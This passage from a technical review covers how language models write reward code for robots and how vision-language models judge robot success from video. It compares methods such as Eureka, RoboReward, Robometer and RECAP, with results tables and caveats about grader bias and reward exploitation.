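| Plug in a charger | **0.67** | 0 |
| Push a T-shaped block | **1.00** | 0.70 |
| Pull a cube with a tool | **0.84** | 0.75 |
| Humanoid: deliver a package | **1.00** | 0.95 |
| Roll a ball | 0.95 | **0.97** |
| Humanoid: push an object | 0.67 | **0.80** |
| Insert a peg | 0.67 | **0.99** |
| Stack cubes | 0.67 | **1.00** |
| Humanoid: basketball | 0 | **0.33** |

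The Reward Design Agent averages higher than Eureka on the tabletop tasks only because of the charger task. Without that task, Eureka leads 0.95 to 0.92. Each task had only three training runs, so a score of 0.67 may just mean that one run failed.

To find out which parts of the program helped, Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks. The video review made the largest difference, raising the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. They report that adding the subtasks then raised success to 1.00. But in the main results, the full program's success rates on these tasks were 0.67 and 1.00, which average only 0.83, so it isn't clear that the subtasks helped. A search takes 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

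### When similar models guide and grade

The Reward Design Agent's clearest advantage is in the instruction scores, which depend on GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 to reduce bias, since a different model had guided the search. But both models come from OpenAI and may make the same errors in interpreting a video.

A search tends to pick policies that its scorer overrates, as also happens with a learned transition model. Suppose GPT-5 overrates the policy it scores highest by 0.14 on average, and GPT-4.1's errors are typically about as large. If GPT-4.1's errors are unrelated to GPT-5's, its rating of that policy will be right on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, GPT-4.1 will overrate the policy by about 0.07. Eureka selects its reward functions without using videos, so its policies would not be overrated in this way, and the comparison would favour the Reward Design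 Agent even if the two methods were equally good.

The basketball task suggests this is a real concern. The humanoid has to catch a ball and put it in the basket. GPT-4.1 gave the Reward Design Agent's policies a perfect 1.00, although they never scored a basket. Lee and colleagues say the rewards for catching discouraged the robot from learning to throw. Without this task, the gap between the two programs' humanoid instruction scores shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

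The thrown package is still a real fault that anybody can see on video, and the success check missed it. So there is fairly good evidence that video review catches such faults, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Ratings from people who didn't know which program had trained each policy would measure it better than ratings from another model.

### What people still supply

Ma and colleagues correctly describe Eureka as free of task-specific prompting and reward templates, but this does not mean that nobody designs the objective.

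| Part of the problem | Eureka | DrEureka | Reward Design Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Mostly the benchmarks' descriptions | People, who also ask for safe movement | The benchmark's descriptions for the arm; Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid ones |
| Simulator and its variables | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers |
| Reward code | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| Selection during the search | Hand-written metric | Hand-written metric | GPT-5's scores from video |
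| Final test | Hand-written metric | Speed and distance on the real robot | Hand-written success check and GPT-4.1's ratings |

The Reward Design Agent comes closest to removing the hand-written metric, because a model selects the candidates. But GPT-5 still receives the success rate and the code of the success check, and its prompt asks for a large bonus when the check is met. The humanoid instructions are also quite detailed, and the one for the package specifies both hands, firm contact and a smooth push. If it had asked only for the package to reach the target, there would have been less reason to object when the robot threw it.

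The simulator's variables limit what the code can reward. The humanoid code given to GPT-5 included hand positions but no contact sensor, so GPT-5 estimated contact from each hand's distance to the centre of the package's rear face. In the published revision, a palm hovering 2 cm from that point scores about 0.89, while one pressed against the package 20 cm to the side scores 0.36. A robot could still push with its torso if it held both hands near the centre.

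Most of the newer systems change how the search works but keep this division of labour. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a tree of candidate rewards, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses pieces of earlier reward functions. Both start from nearly the same prompt as Eureka. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes a function that measures progress through the task, but the code it receives already gives the position of the goal and defines success as an object being within 0.07 of its target. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Text2Reward, which revises its code in response to human feedback and matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids training altogether. The robot makes a single attempt after each call to the language model, which is much faster but gives lower peak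 performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

*DEBATE2CREATE* (2026) extends the search to the robot's body. One language-model agent proposes changes such as longer legs, and another criticises them and writes a reward for the new body. Other models comment on speed, stability, energy use and novelty, but their comments do not determine which design is selected. On five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks, new rewards alone raised the scores of four of the five original robots by 4% to 29%. Changing the body often raised scores far more. For example, a four-legged robot's score rose by 17% with a new reward and nearly tripled with a new body.

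The program selects designs by a hand-written score, which sums the robot's distance from its starting point over every time step. Keeping this score separate from the reward makes it harder for a generated reward to inflate the result. But the score counts distance in every direction equally and has no term for energy or smoothness, so a robot that lurches sideways can score higher than one that walks steadily forwards.

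## From 2024: learned models that judge success from video

Reward code needs numbers such as the angle of a drawer, whether a person or a language model writes it. A simulator provides these numbers, but on a real robot engineers have to measure or estimate them. For a folded shirt, it isn't obvious which numbers to measure. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reward code suits simulators and well-instrumented laboratories better than everyday scenes.

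Watching each attempt and marking it as a success or a failure takes a person a lot of time, so researchers have tried using vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text. Classifiers for single tasks came first. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) describes one model that replaced six of them, though people still had to label every training episode. In 2024, a method called Generative Value Learning used general-purpose models without extra training to estimate how complete a task was in each frame of a video. It shuffled the frames so that the model could not simply raise its estimate with each one.

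### Policies that start from imitation

Many robot policies are now first trained without a reward. A person operates the robot by remote control, and a neural network learns to reproduce the person's commands from the camera images. The largest of these networks are vision-language-action models, which also receive a written instruction, so one network can attempt many tasks. A policy trained this way can reach situations that no demonstration covers, and imitation does not train it to be faster or more reliable than the people it copies. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to improve the policy.

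Imitation also makes sparse rewards more practical, because a policy that already succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

Many imitation-trained policies turn random noise into a movement, as diffusion models do. A method called DSRL leaves such a policy unchanged and trains a second network to choose the noise, which steers the policy towards its better movements. Several experiments below use DSRL.

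### RoboReward and a score for the whole episode

RoboReward, a model released in January 2026, takes an instruction and a video of a complete attempt and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A score of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement.

To learn these scores, the model needed examples of failure, but large public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* creates failures by reversing hindsight relabelling, which turns failures into successes by changing the goal. It keeps a successful video and uses language models to change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows no success at cleaning the pot and partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. *RoboReward* also cuts successful videos short to get unfinished attempts and adds real attempts scored by people, for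 a total of 45,072 training examples. Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of its two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

People checked all 2,831 test examples. The larger model had an average error of 0.665, the lowest of 22 models, though GPT-5 mini came close at 0.691. For comparison, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

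The researchers then used the score as a reward to refine an imitation-trained policy on a small WidowX arm. They compared the score with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, and with a person's success labels. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
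| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The Google model had an average error of 0.906 in the benchmark, so the more accurate of the two models also produced the better policies. Two models and two tasks are little evidence for a general rule, but the researchers found the same pattern in simulation, where reward accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83.

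The judge's accuracy matters especially early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and the judge classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly. On average, it approves 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. This may be one reason a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse in the simulated tests than a learned score from 1 to 5, which trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal.

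### TOPReward and the probability of one word

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) used no reward training in *TOPReward*. They suspected that open models interpret videos better than their written percentages suggest, because language models are unreliable at producing numbers. Their prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, followed by "Decide whether the above statement is True or not." A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "True".

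On 150 successful videos, the average reward was −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. Even a successful video typically gets a low probability, but a reward only has to be higher for better behaviour.

The usual measure for such methods is value-order correlation, which equals 1 if the scores rise throughout a successful video. With Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, TOPReward averaged 0.94 on 497 videos, compared with 0.32 for Generative Value Learning with the same model. The measure's weakness is that scores based only on elapsed time would also get 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether a score depends on the instruction, so they also tested mismatched instructions.

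On a real robot, TOPReward used its score to weight demonstrations for imitation, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. Steps where the score rose counted for more. A rise of 2 gave a step a weight of about 1.5, and the maximum weight was 2. The experiment used 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on a small arm, with ten trials per task for each policy. Policies trained with the weights completed 68% of the subtasks on average, compared with 48% for ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations. They did better on all six tasks, which is encouraging, but telling good steps from bad in a fixed set of demonstrations is easier than supplying a reward to a policy that keeps changing.

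### Robometer and learning from comparisons

Many trained progress models use labels based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a successful video is labeled 0.5, whatever it shows. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way because nobody knows how far they got. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also trained their model to pick the better of two videos, which let it learn from failures.

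Robometer's training data includes over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. A program built the comparisons by pairing a success with a failure at the same task, a video that matched the instruction with one that didn't, and a normal video with one that partly ran backwards. This removed the need for people to compare clips, which they had done for Christiano and colleagues' reward model. Given an instruction and the video so far, Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success for each frame.

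Liang and colleagues measured how much the comparisons helped on videos from laboratories with no recordings in the training data. Both measures in the table have a maximum of 1.

| Training | Scores rise during successful videos | Failed, partial and successful attempts ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels from successes | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| The same, with comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts as well | 0.94 | 0.64 |

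The first measure hardly changes, while the second doubles. The second is more relevant to reinforcement learning because a reward has to separate good attempts from bad ones.

On a real arm, Robometer's reward raised the success rate of π0, a vision-language-action model, from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice. The smaller RoboReward model raised the rate to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. Robometer's output also determined when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to put the objects back.

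### Two benchmarks with opposite winners

Chen et al. and Liang et al. each tested the other team's method and found their own better. The version of TOPReward in the table uses the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

| Test | Who ran it | TOPReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise during successful videos | Robometer's team | 0.40 | **0.94** |
| Attempts ranked correctly | Robometer's team | 0.13 | **0.64** |
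| Scores rise during successful videos | TOPReward's team | **0.94** | 0.86 |
| Successes score higher than failures | TOPReward's team | **0.94** | 0.93 |
| Videos matched to one of 20 instructions | TOPReward's team | **0.42** | 0.15 |

The teams used different videos and slightly different correlation formulas, but these differences seem too small to explain a drop from 0.94 to 0.40. The prompt is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues found that putting their question in a chat format can lower TOPReward's scores substantially. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface requires that format, TOPReward did worse than Generative Value Learning. If Liang and colleagues used a chat format or different wording, they may have tested a weaker version of the method. Either way, an engineer can't rely on a published score without repeating the test with the same prompt on videos of their own robot.

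### RECAP and one human label per episode

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, keeps a person as the judge but needs only one success label per episode. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, applied it to a vision-language-action model that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The reward at each step is

- 0 at the end of a successful episode,
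- −*C* at the end of a failed one,
- −1 at every other step.

The best policy therefore succeeds as quickly as possible, if *C* is large enough. If *C* were small, a quick failure could earn more reward than a slow success, just as an early fall could earn more than a long walk. At 50 commands a second, a success that takes 200 seconds accumulates a penalty of about 10,000, so *C* has to exceed that.

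A second network learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. For a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps left. Suppose it predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50, so those actions have an advantage of

−50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50.

If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. The training program labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and negative otherwise. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When the policy controls the robot, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

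People also take over during some episodes to correct mistakes, and the program labels all their corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumes the corrections are good.

RECAP more than doubled successes per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations for each task. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Assembling boxes took two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second.

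Those results combine the effects of the reward and the corrections. A narrower test separates them. The original policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, which the raters now counted as a failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that success labels alone can remove a specific fault, at least with one shirt that always starts in the same position.

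Other groups have since adapted RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a version for a humanoid that works in shops. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses another version as a baseline and labels only the top 30% of advantages as positive. Physical Intelligence later developed RL tokens for precise tasks. This method trains a small policy connected to the large model and needs only minutes or hours of practice.

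### Success visitation matching

RECAP's second network learns to recognise progress from success labels. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, used the same kind of label to build a dense reward directly. They trained a classifier on the robot's own attempts to estimate *f*, the probability that a given state and action came from a successful episode rather than a failed one. The reward is

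*r* = success + λ log[*f* / (1 − *f*)],

where success is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The logarithm is 2.2 when *f* is 0.9, 0 when *f* is 0.5 and −2.2 when *f* is 0.1. The program limits it to a fixed range and updates the classifier after every episode.

This bonus depends on the action, so it isn't a change in potential, and Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. Tsao and colleagues instead prove that if the same action in the same state always has the same result, any policy that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original one. This holds mainly because a robot that repeats a step from a successful episode can also repeat the rest of that episode, so it gains nothing by straying from the path to success. The guarantee fails when results depend on chance. For example, a wild throw that once landed in the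 box could keep earning a bonus even when it misses. The proof also uses exact counts of past steps, whereas the experiments use a neural network.

In simulation, π0 reached 90% success on four tasks in about half as many steps as it needed with the success label alone. On another set of simulated tasks, the method worked better than progress estimates from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method had no advantage over an established imitation method when the robot learned from scratch with 200 demonstrations.

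The researchers also tested it on three tasks with a real WidowX arm. Policies trained with it succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task, while those trained on success labels alone failed to improve on two of the three, including opening a drawer. In the RoboReward experiment, however, a policy trained with the same learning algorithm on the same kind of arm learned to open a drawer from a person's success labels. So a sparse reward can be enough to improve an imitation-trained policy, but it doesn't do so reliably.

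### Unfamiliar robots and scenes

A model's error can vary widely from one set of videos to another, so a laboratory with a new robot can't tell from the average how accurate the model will be. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of the 22 models, but its error on videos of one two-armed robot was 1.39, worse than always answering 3. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.37 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.49 on a set in which robots moved objects without grasping them.

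Progress can be harder still to estimate from single frames. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to place a frame on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using labels based on elapsed time. Training reduced the model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302. But if the test frames were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 0.5 would give an error of only 0.273. A constant reward would teach a robot nothing, whereas the paper's rewards improved policies in simulation and on four real tasks, so average error is a poor guide to whether a reward is useful.

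### Mistakes followed by recovery

Suppose a robot drops a bottle, picks it up again and finishes the task. Progress labels based on elapsed time rise steadily throughout the video, even during the drop. Reversed videos provide examples of falling progress, but they may show motions that no real mistake produces, such as a bottle flying up from the table into the gripper.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded real mistakes instead. Their 3,156 episodes show a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and 418 periods when something went wrong, such as an empty grasp. The labelled mistakes make up only about 1.3% of the frames.

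Wang and colleagues also address errors caused by averaging. If a picture could come from 30% or 70% of the way through a task, a model that predicts the average will output 50%, which is wrong in both cases. Their model keeps both possibilities and selects the one closer to its previous estimate. It tracked progress more accurately than an earlier method, but they did not train a policy with it. All their episodes also end in success, so the data contain no uncorrected mistakes.

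### Long tasks and untrained policies

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, tested several video judges on the harder job of training policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks, including SOLE-R1, a video-language model proposed as a robot's only source of reward (*SOLE-R1*, 2026). Their own method, RoboStep, divides a task into steps. A language model writes reward code for each step, and a vision-language model checks from images whether the step is complete before the next step's reward is used.

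| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep | 49.0% |
| SOLE-R1 | 11.8% |
| Reward for final success only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Models, progress version | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

Most of the judges did worse than a plain reward for success. The comparison favours RoboStep, because its code can use exact positions from the simulator, while the judges work from images. Starting from untrained policies also put the judges at a disadvantage, since RoboReward and Robometer had produced their gains on real robots with policies that already succeeded some of the time. Still, the results suggest that these judges can't yet replace demonstrations or a well-designed dense reward.

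A model may be better used to judge whether one step is complete than to estimate how far along the whole task is. When Zhang, Yi and colleagues replaced the visual check with hand-written rules, average success rose to 58.8%. But the visual check did better than the rules on tasks with cloth and liquids, probably because it is hard to write a rule for when a fold is finished.

### When a policy learns from the judge's mistakes

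Liang and colleagues' comparison with RoboReward includes the clearest measured case of a faulty judge misleading a real robot. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The program treated that score as success and ended the episode, so the robot received the full reward for the mistake and had no chance to correct it. Further practice then reinforced the behaviour, as it had in 2017 when people approved false grasps.

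Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between 55% and 85% success to this fault, but they had an interest in the result, and they don't report how many of the failures involved the wrong object. The judge made a common error that training amplified, so the case doesn't show that the policy found a weakness nobody could have foreseen.

Researchers can detect such failures only if they measure success independently of the reward. In the *SOLE-R1* experiments, the researchers use the true success signal only for evaluation, and neither the policy nor the reward model receives it during training.

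### What people still decide

None of these methods needs a formula for how far a shirt is from being folded, but people still define the task.

| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | RECAP's espresso must be ready within 200 seconds, without a spill. *SOLE-R1* counts an object as lifted even if the robot then drops it. |
| Labels | Raters judge several aspects of each RECAP episode, and a rule combines their answers into one label. |
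| Training data | Liang and colleagues chose which robots and failures to include, and which videos to pair. |
| Prompt | Chen and colleagues chose "True" over "Yes" because it separated successes from failures best. |
| When an episode ends | The RoboReward experiments stopped after 70 steps. Robometer's estimate of success can end an episode early. |

A time limit is part of the definition of success. RECAP's robot has 600 seconds to assemble and stack a box, and most of its failures occur because it runs out of time. A factory that could wait longer would record a higher success rate for the same policy.
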